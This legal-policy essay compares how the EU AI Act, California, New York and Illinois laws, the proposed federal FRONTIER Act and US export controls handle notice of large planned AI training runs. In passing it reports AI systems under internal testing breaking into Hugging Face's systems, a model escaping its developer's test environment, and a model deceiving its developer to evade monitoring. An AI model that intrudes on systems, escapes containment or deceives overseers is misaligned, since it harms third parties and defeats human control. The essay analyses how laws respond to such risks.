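Article 52 does not specify who must know that a model will cross the threshold. The duty falls on the provider, so presumably the provider's knowledge counts, and an outside researcher's guess about a company's next run would not trigger the duty. But a company knows things only through its people, who may learn them at different times. The engineer who reserves the chips may know in March, while the legal department finds out in August. If only the legal department's knowledge counted, a company could postpone its duty by not telling its lawyers how much compute it plans to use.

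The European Commission's guidelines move the test from actual knowledge to foresight. The Commission considers that notice may be due once the provider "can reasonably foresee" that the model is "reasonably likely" to cross the threshold, which is close to a "reason to know" standard. Since the provider should also estimate training compute before the run, it would struggle to avoid notice by arguing that nobody had done the calculation.

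The guidelines also seem to lower the required degree of certainty. Knowing that something *will* happen means being nearly sure of it, which is more than finding it reasonably likely. Suppose again that in April a team has one candidate design below the threshold and one above it, and will choose between them in June. Nobody knows before June that the threshold will be crossed, so the Act's wording would not require notice before then, but under the guidelines notice could be due in April if the larger design is likely enough.

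Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. A provider facing a fine could argue that officials may not change "known" to "likely" through a non-binding document. The Commission could reply that Recital 112 refers to what providers "are able to know", which concerns what they could find out, not what they have found out. That reply seems strong when a company has already reserved chips for a training run of a certain size. It is much weaker for the team that has yet to choose a design, because in April no amount of diligence would reveal whether its model will cross the threshold.

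The guidelines also leave room for dispute about when notice is due, because they only ask for an estimate at some point before the run. In the example, the board approves the project and its budget on 1 March 2027. If the budget includes the compute figure, it is hard to deny that the company knows the model will cross the threshold, and notice is due by 15 March, 170 days before pretraining. But a company that made its formal estimate on 31 August might count two weeks from then and notify on 14 September, eleven days after the run had passed 10^25 operations. The March budget would be good evidence against that company, and the requirement to notify "without delay" would also count against it. A rule requiring the estimate when the budget is approved would have avoided this dispute.

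Unlike the American proposal, the Act does not limit how far in advance a provider may have to give notice. A provider would have to give notice now of a training run two years away if it knew that the run would take place and how large it would be. Few companies can know that, so in practice the knowledge test excludes the distant ambitions that the 2023 American order might have covered.

### Models that nobody has marketed

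The Act's definitions create a more serious difficulty than the meaning of "known". Under Article 3, a provider is someone who develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, *and places it on the market*. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Under Recital 97, obligations should apply once a model is on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model is marketed or put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads that exclusion as covering planning, pretraining and post-training.

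Taken literally, these provisions do not require anyone to give notice while a company is still planning its training run. At that stage the company is not yet a provider, it has no general-purpose model, and its work is outside the Act.

The literal reading fits poorly with Recital 112, under which the notice should help officials "to anticipate the placing on the market" of a model. A notice cannot do that if it is due only after the model has been marketed. On the literal reading, the words "will be met" could still apply, for example, to a model already on sale, trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, whose provider plans to train it further.

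The Commission avoids the problem by looking at what the developer intends to do with the model. In its guidelines, it told companies that, as of 2 August 2025, were planning to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market" to notify within two weeks. Its *General FAQ* similarly calls for notice from providers "when developing" such a model, and about models "to be placed on the EU market". The guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its large pretraining run, which fits the idea that duties can apply to a future product before its release.

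This is probably the better interpretation, since it gives both the knowledge test and the recital a purpose. But it requires the developer to intend to market the model in the EU as well as know that it will cross the threshold, and Article 52 contains no intent test. A company can know that its model will cross the threshold before deciding whether to market it in the EU, because laboratories often settle release details only after testing the model. An undecided company could argue that it has nothing to report, and the Commission would need evidence to show otherwise, such as a sales forecast that included European customers.

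If a developer intends to keep a model for itself, whether it must give notice depends on whether internal use can count as placing the model on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, treats this as an open question and examines two arguments that it can. One relies on the Act's definition of marketing, which includes supplying a model for use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. A company arguably does this when it gives its own staff a model to work with. Pistillo doubts that "placing on the market" naturally means this, and notes that the reading would remove most of the difference between marketing a product and "putting it into service", which the Act treats as separate events.

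He finds the other argument more persuasive. Laboratories rarely use a model without building it into a system, such as a coding agent, that has tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. A laboratory that gives its European staff an in-house coding agent may have placed the model inside it on the market.

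Recital 97 also has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, adds that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. If that is right, the exception does not help a developer whose model stays in the systemic-risk class. The 2025 guidelines do not repeat this limit. They treat internal use as placing a model on the market only when the process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A laboratory could rely on the guidelines to argue that its coding agent is a convenience and not essential to its products. That argument becomes harder to believe as AI does more of the work of building the next commercial model.

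Location also matters. If a company trains a model in California and only its staff there use it, it is hard to see how the model has reached the EU market. Pistillo suggests that some of the Act's rules for AI systems might still apply if the company shared the system's research output with employees in Europe, but this falls well short of a clear duty to announce a training run in advance.

Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes the Act's reliance on marketing as a structural flaw. Its main example is a summer 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were being tested internally at the time, a stage that the definitions appear to leave out.

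### Contesting the classification, and designation without notice

When a provider notifies, it may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it must supply the evidence. Before training, this can include forecast benchmark scores based on smaller models' results, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training data. Planned safeguards do not support this argument, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still has risks that the provider must manage.

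A provider that accepts the classification need send little more than a compute figure, but one that contests it has to explain how capable it expects the model to be. The AI Office may therefore receive the most detailed forecasts about weaker models. The developer of a record-breaking model has no grounds to contest the classification, so it can simply report its compute to two significant figures and the method used to estimate it.

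To succeed, the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of the notice and considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. As the frontier advances, providers of models just over the threshold should find it easier to avoid the classification. The provider has the right to respond to a draft decision before the Commission rejects its arguments, but submitting them does not suspend its obligations. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially. For a planned model, some of those facts are forecasts, so the developer could have to notify again if the model turns out stronger than expected.

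If the Commission learns of a systemic-risk model that a provider failed to report, it may designate the model itself and fine the provider. The provider's obligations then date back to when the model met the condition. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In that case, the obligations start when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months.

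Designation helps with models that are strong despite little training compute. It doesn't help when a developer hides a planned run, because the Commission can designate only a model, and by the time the model exists it is too late to prepare.

### The duty in practice

Outsiders cannot tell whether any developer has notified the Commission before starting a training run. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and maintain a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one, and no notice about a planned model seems to have become public. Providers submit their documents through EU SEND, which the Commission describes as confidential. Even a complete list might not show when each provider gave notice.

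For the first year, the Commission could not punish companies for failing to notify it. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Such a channel is particularly useful when the duty to notify depends on when a company knew, because the people who can say are mostly its employees.

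The office is fairly small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that it had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

The AI Office used its new powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, so the office evidently had some idea who they were, either from notices or from its own research. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman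 said the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. All of these measures concern existing models, and there is no public sign that the Commission has pursued a company for failing to report a planned training run.

The European Commission's consolidated version of the Act shows that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, did not change the notification duty in Article 52. The 10^25 threshold also appears to be unchanged, although the Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In October 2025, the Commission's Joint Research Centre presented six reports by outside experts on classifying models, including one on training compute thresholds (JRC, 2025).

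Raising the threshold to the American level of 10^26 would exempt developers of mid-sized models, but it would also weaken early notice at the frontier. The example model would still be covered. However, if the team made the modest cut in training data that takes pretraining just below 10^26, the developer would have nothing to report unless post-training raised the total above the threshold.

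## California, New York, Illinois and the federal FRONTIER Act bill: duties that begin when training begins

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer comes under the law when it starts to train a large enough model, and it does not have to give notice of a plan to do so. In California and New York, whether a model is large enough depends partly on what the company intends for the rest of the training run, but the company does not have to report that intention. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply a similar design nationwide.

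California's governor signed the earliest of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended, in which companies design and publish their own safety practices and the state checks on them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law is also a much reduced version of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down before they began training. SB 53 does not require any such step before training.

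### Why the California definition mentions intent

In the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or "initiated the training of," such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much compute to train it.

Because SB 53 counts the compute a company intends to use, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run. The definition of the model is based on compute already used, and on that day the developer has used almost none. In the worked example, the run starts on 1 September 2027 and passes 10^26 operations on 29 September. The company qualifies on 1 September. If only past compute counted, a company new to the frontier could train for four weeks before it qualified.

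Intent alone does not bring a newcomer under SB 53. When the board approves the project on 1 March, the company intends to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but has not initiated any training, so SB 53 does not yet cover it if it is a newcomer. Requiring training to have begun also makes the test easier to apply than the open-ended intent test in the 2023 executive order. An investigator only has to establish how much compute an existing run is meant to use, which its settings (parameters, tokens, reserved chips) will usually reveal.

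The threshold covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A team that trimmed its data to bring pretraining down to 9.9 × 10^25 operations would therefore still cross the threshold if post-training used just over 10^24 operations, about 1% of the pretraining total.

A company can apparently become a frontier developer just by deciding to train an existing model further, before the extra training starts. Suppose it pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and decides months later to add 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. When it decides, it has already initiated the training and now intends to exceed 10^26 operations, so it meets both parts of the definition.

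The clause also protects small companies that build on other people's models. A start-up that lightly fine-tunes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has arguably trained a frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. But the start-up has not itself used that much compute and does not intend to, so it is not a frontier developer.

### What falls due in California

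SB 53 places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Publish a transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | At or before release |
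| Send the state summaries of risk assessments of internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

The framework describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It must cover unreleased models, including how the company protects their weights and manages the risks of using them internally. But the framework is a general policy, so a company that already has one can start a new training run without changing it.

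The start of training therefore matters less than the definition suggests. "Frontier developer" describes a company, which doesn't need to qualify again once it has trained one frontier model. According to outside estimates reported by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI and xAI already had models trained with more than 10^26 operations in October 2025. If those estimates are right, both companies have been frontier developers since the law took effect, and their next run creates no new duty on its first day. Only a company's first frontier run changes its legal position, and the main immediate consequence is that a company with enough revenue needs a framework.

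The state will probably first learn of an established company's new model from the quarterly summary. In the example, internal use begins in December 2027, so a summary on a three-month schedule could arrive as late as March, after the February release. The duty covers "any assessment" of internal use, so a company that has made none has nothing to summarise, although its framework should commit it to making assessments.

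An incident report can arrive earlier, since an incident does not have to involve a released model, but the definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of the weights, or loss of control of the model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if its behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Unless somebody was hurt, the 2026 break-ins by models under internal testing would probably have been reportable only if the models had also deceived their developers in this way. On a literal reading, an incident in the first four weeks of the example run would not involve a "frontier model", because the run would not yet have used 10^26 operations.

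### The revenue test

The revenue test is meant to spare small companies, and financial accounts are easier to check than compute. SB 53 also avoids part of Bommasani and colleagues' objection to size tests, because it uses revenue only to sort companies that have already met the compute test.

The test works badly for a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell. It could spend billions on a model for its own researchers and have almost no revenue. It would not need a framework or have to send summaries of internal use, and it would never owe a transparency report if it never released the model. It would still have to report incidents, but it would face no civil penalty under the three state laws for failing to do so, because those penalties apply only to large developers. This is a strange result, because officials are least likely to hear in other ways about a laboratory that keeps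 its model in-house.

Using the previous year's revenue also causes a delay. If a developer first passes $500 million during 2027, it does not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028. By then, the developer in the example would have finished pretraining, and its staff would have been using the model for some weeks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced much of the original with California's language. The first version also required a model's training to have cost over $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, but the final version dropped that condition. The amended text, the New York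 State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps the words "or intends to use" and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois definitions closely track those in the other two states, and they mostly do, but the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, leaves out the intent words. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using the threshold amount of compute.

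A newcomer could argue that in Illinois it becomes a frontier developer only when its run passes 10^26 operations, on 29 September in the example, because legislators had seen California's text and chose not to copy the part about future compute. The state could answer that this reading makes the word "initiates" redundant, because a company whose run has passed the threshold already "trains" a frontier model. The state's answer seems stronger to me, but a few more words in the statute would have avoided the dispute.

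New York and Illinois also added a filing that California does not require. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. This is the closest any of the three laws comes to requiring prior notice. A newcomer with enough revenue becomes a large frontier developer, and begins developing a frontier model, when it starts training, so it must file by the day the run begins. Neither law allows a grace period for this filing, although Illinois gives a new large developer 90 days to arrange its first audit.

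The statement gives only the company's names, its addresses in the state, its main owners and three contacts. The company must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. A new training run does not require an update, so an official reading an established developer's statement will learn that the company trains frontier models, but not that it is about to train another.

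New York could require more information without a new law. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office" that administers the Act, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate text also lets that office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. A rule requiring large developers to list the runs they plan for the next six months would arguably be allowed, and it would restore much of the 2024 federal proposal. A developer could object that the Act's examples of further reporting concern safety practices and incidents, not future products, although one example, "sharing plans and protocols", is vague enough to support either side.

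Such a rule might still miss some projects. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and the Illinois filing has a similar limit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three laws reach effectively every major developer in the world because people in these states can use their models. That reasoning depends on the models being released, and it is hard to say that a model is already in New York if a company is training it in Texas and has shown it to nobody.

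| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts compute the developer intends to use | Yes | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Test for a large developer | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Revenue over $500 million in the previous year | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
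| Registration | None | Before the company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model | Before the company develops, deploys or operates a frontier model | Within 90 days of qualifying as large |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Not law |

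New York and Illinois also require quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, but they give developers less freedom over timing, because a developer that wants a different schedule needs the agency's agreement. In 2027, large developers in Illinois must send these summaries but do not yet have to publish the framework that explains how they make the assessments.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules. The bill grew out of a discussion draft that, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence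 in AI Regulation*, would have made the three states' rules federal.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a developer much as Illinois does. It covers a developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model using the threshold compute, but it omits the words about intended compute. A newcomer has a stronger argument for late coverage than in Illinois, because "initiated" would still have a use on the newcomer's reading. It would cover a run that has passed 10^26 operations but has not finished, which in the example is the six days from 29 September to 5 October.

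Coverage could be delayed further because the bill counts a foundation model only if someone has made it available or used it in interstate or foreign commerce. A half-trained model arguably fails that condition, in which case the example company would have no frontier model until its staff began using it in December. The sponsors probably added the condition to tie the bill to Congress's power over commerce, not to postpone duties. Other provisions assume earlier coverage, including one that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's *development* if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Still, it would be awkward if the government could stop development but had no assurance of being told when it began.

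Registration would come later than in the states. Once the bill's one-year transition had passed, a new large developer would have 90 days after first qualifying to file its disclosure statement. Even a developer that qualified on the first day of the example run could file as late as 30 November 2027, eight weeks after pretraining ended.

The bill's size tests suit AI laboratories better than the state test does. The lower revenue requirement would cover companies that have modest sales but spend heavily on development. A laboratory with no sales would still not be covered, because a large developer must meet both the revenue and spending requirements. Very large developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to their records and report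 to the Commerce Department at least every six months. The verifier would probably see the budget for the next training run and could mention it, but the bill does not require a report on planned training.

The bill also improves on the state laws for models that have not yet reached the public, because it defines a reportable incident more broadly. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, would count even if nobody was hurt. Representative Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, supported the bill by pointing to a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

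The power to change the thresholds by rule is much less useful, because it only allows increases. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. The sponsors evidently feared that the number of covered models would grow too fast. That was reasonable, since Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. But most of Anthropic's frontier models have stayed within 10^26, so a regulator may need to lower the threshold instead. The bill directs the Under Secretary to account for better algorithms and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, but if that called for a lower threshold, only Congress could set it.

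California's Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 and advise the legislature, which can raise or lower the threshold only by passing a law.

The bill would also prevent states from filling the gap. Section 9 would stop them from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. The covered disclosures include training information related to catastrophic risk, so a state probably could not require notice of a planned training run for safety reasons. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to protect existing laws. If courts accepted the summary's reading, the bill would remove the only two American laws that count intended compute, without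 a similar replacement.

As of early December 2026, the bill does not appear to have advanced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### An easily proved date that comes late

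The main advantage of this design is that the start of training is much easier to date than the adoption of a plan, because a training run produces its own records. The design also avoids false alarms, since a company that abandons its plan before training has no report to file or withdraw.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 on broader grounds in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law. They argue that policymakers risk entrenching bad rules if they act too early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about risks that later laws can use. They regard it as a first step, and they want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also list recursive self-improvement among the problems the state still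 has to address.

The example supports the complaint that officials get no warning. Under the EU's rules, notice of the planned model could be due by 15 March 2027, two weeks after the board's vote. But if the developer is an established American company, California, New York and Illinois would probably learn nothing about the model until internal use began in December, unless there was an incident. By then the states could no longer ask how the company would protect the weights during the training run.

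Earlier reports would also help officials gather evidence. Singer and colleagues stress how uncertain the path of AI development is, and one way to reduce that uncertainty is to compare what developers expected from a model with what they got. For a fair comparison, officials need a forecast that the developer wrote before training. The three state laws and the federal bill don't require one, although many developers already make such forecasts for their own use.

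## US export controls and investment rules: knowledge, reason to know and red flags

US export controls routinely deal with future events, because a sale's legality can depend on what the buyer will do with the goods months later. The rules therefore define how sure a seller must be about a future event before the law treats the seller as knowing it. Neither the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal nor the EU's notification duty settled that degree of certainty.

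### Knowledge of something that has not happened

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which mainly cover civilian goods, software and technology with possible military uses. In section 772.1 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations, BIS defines knowledge of a circumstance to include both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". An investigator can infer this awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them.

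The wording about probability matters most for future events, since a customer's plans are rarely certain. According to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, the export rules adopted this wording in 1996 from anti-bribery law, which has used it since 1988. The blog sums up the standard as the question "What did you really think was happening?"

The definition gives no figure for a high probability. In 2004 BIS proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" and adding a safe harbour for exporters who dealt properly with warning signs, but the current definition still has the older wording. The difference would matter to a team choosing between a design below 10^26 operations and one above it. If there is a 60% chance that the team will choose the larger design, the run is more likely than not to cross the threshold, but few lawyers would call 60% a high probability.

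The regulations also treat "reason to know" as another way of saying "knowledge". The phrase usually covers mere carelessness, but an exporter can argue that the definition here requires actual awareness, even if investigators may infer it from circumstances.

### End-use controls and red flags

Most export controls depend on what an item is and where it is going, but an end-use control depends on what the recipient will do with it. Section 744.23, set out in BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, requires a licence to export certain chips and computers if the exporter knows, at the time of export, that they will go into a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The regulations define a supercomputer by its computing capacity and the space it occupies, so the exporter may have to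 know how large a machine will be before it exists. Similarly, a developer would have to know how much compute a planned model will take.

The section also requires a company to get a licence for certain chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology if it knows that a Chinese chip factory will use them but *does not know* whether the factory makes advanced chips. An AI rule could similarly require a report from a developer that has approved a large run but cannot yet tell whether the run will pass 10^26 operations.

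BIS's *"Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* explains how exporters should act when a duty depends on their knowledge. A red flag is an abnormal circumstance that suggests an improper use, user or destination. For example, a small bakery may order several sophisticated lasers, or a buyer may offer cash for an expensive product that companies normally finance. An exporter can rely on what the customer says, and generally has no duty to investigate further, unless it sees a red flag. It must then inquire and reassess everything it has learned. If the customer cannot explain the red flag, the exporter should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for instance in a licence application. If it goes ahead anyway, BIS may find that it had the relevant knowledge.

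Some red flags concern a customer's plans. One arises when an exporter knows that a customer intends to make supercomputers or restricted chips. Another is a factory's order for equipment more advanced than its current products require. BIS treats such an order as evidence that the factory makes or intends to make advanced chips. A cloud company could draw a similar inference if a customer reserved 100,000 chips and said they were for a small chatbot.

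The guidance also tells companies not to "self-blind", for example by instructing sales staff to stop customers from discussing the real end use. Such a policy would not protect a company from liability, and BIS would usually count it as an aggravating factor.

### Knowledge by letter

The government can avoid a dispute about what an exporter knew by telling the exporter directly that it needs a licence. Under section 744.23 and similar provisions, BIS may do this for a particular export when there is an unacceptable risk of a prohibited end use. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. If an official gives the notice orally, BIS must follow it with a written one within two working days. In August 2022, for instance, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China. From then on, Nvidia needed the licence whether or not it knew of any particular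 buyer's military plans.

A company that has not received a letter must still act on what it knows. The letter is therefore a useful addition to a general knowledge test, because the agency can remove doubt in cases it has noticed without excusing companies it has overlooked. The January 2024 survey of AI developers was not backed by a general duty of this kind.

### Whose knowledge counts

An employee may know a decisive fact that the compliance department does not. BIS says in its guidance that the law can attribute an employee's knowledge to the firm, but it also says that the guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. Export Law Blog pointed out, in writing about charges against Amplifier Research, that the definition of knowledge does not address when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something.

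In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. The United States had put the university on its list of restricted buyers in 2015 because of its work on supercomputers. Cadence sold to it under a different customer name, Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, employees in China knew who the customer was and hid it from the company's export compliance staff. The head of sales there had told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. The compliance staff's ignorance did not protect the company, but because Cadence pleaded guilty, no court had to decide how far an employee's knowledge counts as the firm's.

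A company can also know all the relevant facts but misunderstand the law. In April 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than seven million drives to Huawei without licences. Seagate knew who its customer was. The dispute was about whether the export rules covered drives made abroad. BIS alleged that Seagate had wrongly considered only the last stage of manufacturing, while Seagate said it had believed the sales were lawful. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by calculating its pretraining compute correctly but leaving out post-training that the law requires it to count.

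### Chips and cloud access used to train AI

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied these principles to AI training for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warns that an exporter may need a licence to send advanced chips to a cloud provider if it knows the provider will use them for such training. A licence may also be necessary when chips already abroad are transferred or used for such training, or when an American provides services that may assist it.

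In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The exporter therefore has to consider both whether the chips will be used to train a model and how that model will be used. A chip seller may well know that a customer trains models, but it will seldom know what someone will do with a general-purpose model that does not exist yet, so the requirement is narrower than it first appears. BIS still gave foreign companies a reason to be cautious by warning that it could add them to its list of restricted buyers for supporting such training, even if they had broken no rule.

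BIS issued separate guidance on the same day to help exporters recognise suspicious customers. According to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department announces new export compliance expectations related to artificial intelligence*, BIS told exporters to look more closely at data centres that can supply more than 10 megawatts to advanced chips, because such sites may be able to train large models. The 100,000 chips in the worked example would need about ten times that much power, at roughly a kilowatt each.

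BIS does not appear to have withdrawn the policy statement, which rests on older end-use controls, including section 744.22 on military intelligence. But a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now covers much of the same activity with a simpler test. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new section 744.24, under which an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

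If the chips in the worked example reach their peak of 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, each one counts for 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units, and 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 750 chips would need more than twelve years to complete the example's pretraining, so the threshold is far below what a frontier run requires. The exporter does not have to know what a model is for, or even that the customer trains models. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in third countries.

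The new rule also adds together data centres that operate as a unified whole, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between linked sites. It covers later changes in use. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Reporting appears mainly as a condition of an exemption. The rule extends licence requirements to five more countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exporters can still ship there to qualifying American-owned users if they report the transactions.

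The same rule removed the export classification for AI model weights, which BIS had created in January 2025 for some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. As originally worded, one red flag in the BIS guidance therefore refers to a classification that no longer exists. The red flag arose before the model existed, when a cloud provider was about to help train a model covered by the classification for a customer headquartered outside a list of favoured countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

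### The proposed duty on cloud providers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department came closer to a reporting duty by proposing a rule that would have required American cloud providers to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model.

Under the proposed rule, a provider had to report when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result in the training" of a large model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). Knowledge was defined as in export controls, where it includes awareness that something is highly probable. A large model was one that met the technical conditions for a dual-use foundation model, or had other technical parameters of concern, and could help with attacks such as social engineering or finding software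 vulnerabilities (Mondaq, *US Department of Commerce issues proposed rule impacting AI*). The duty also covered changes to existing arrangements that could result in such training, and it extended to providers' foreign resellers.

The provider would have had 15 calendar days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to file a report, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). The transaction could come well before the training. In the department's example, described in Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on an American provider's machines. The provider would have had to report the agreement without waiting for the training run, and to include the estimated number of operations and the expected start and finish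 dates.

Suppose the example developer were foreign and signed a cloud contract for its training run on 1 April 2027. The report would have been due by 16 April, 138 days before pretraining.

A provider may not know whether a customer has reserved chips for training or for serving an existing model. Under the proposal, it would also have had to judge whether an untrained model *could* help with cyberattacks. The words "could result" would have encouraged providers to report almost any very large reservation by a foreign company, so officials would have received many reports about ordinary business. The proposal also did not cover American customers, or developers that own their data centres, so it would have missed many of the largest training runs.

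The department does not appear to have adopted the rule, which was based on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the training reports. The other, Executive Order 13984, which he had signed in his first term, was mainly about identifying foreign customers of cloud services, so it supports the proposal's identity checks more than a report on a future AI model.

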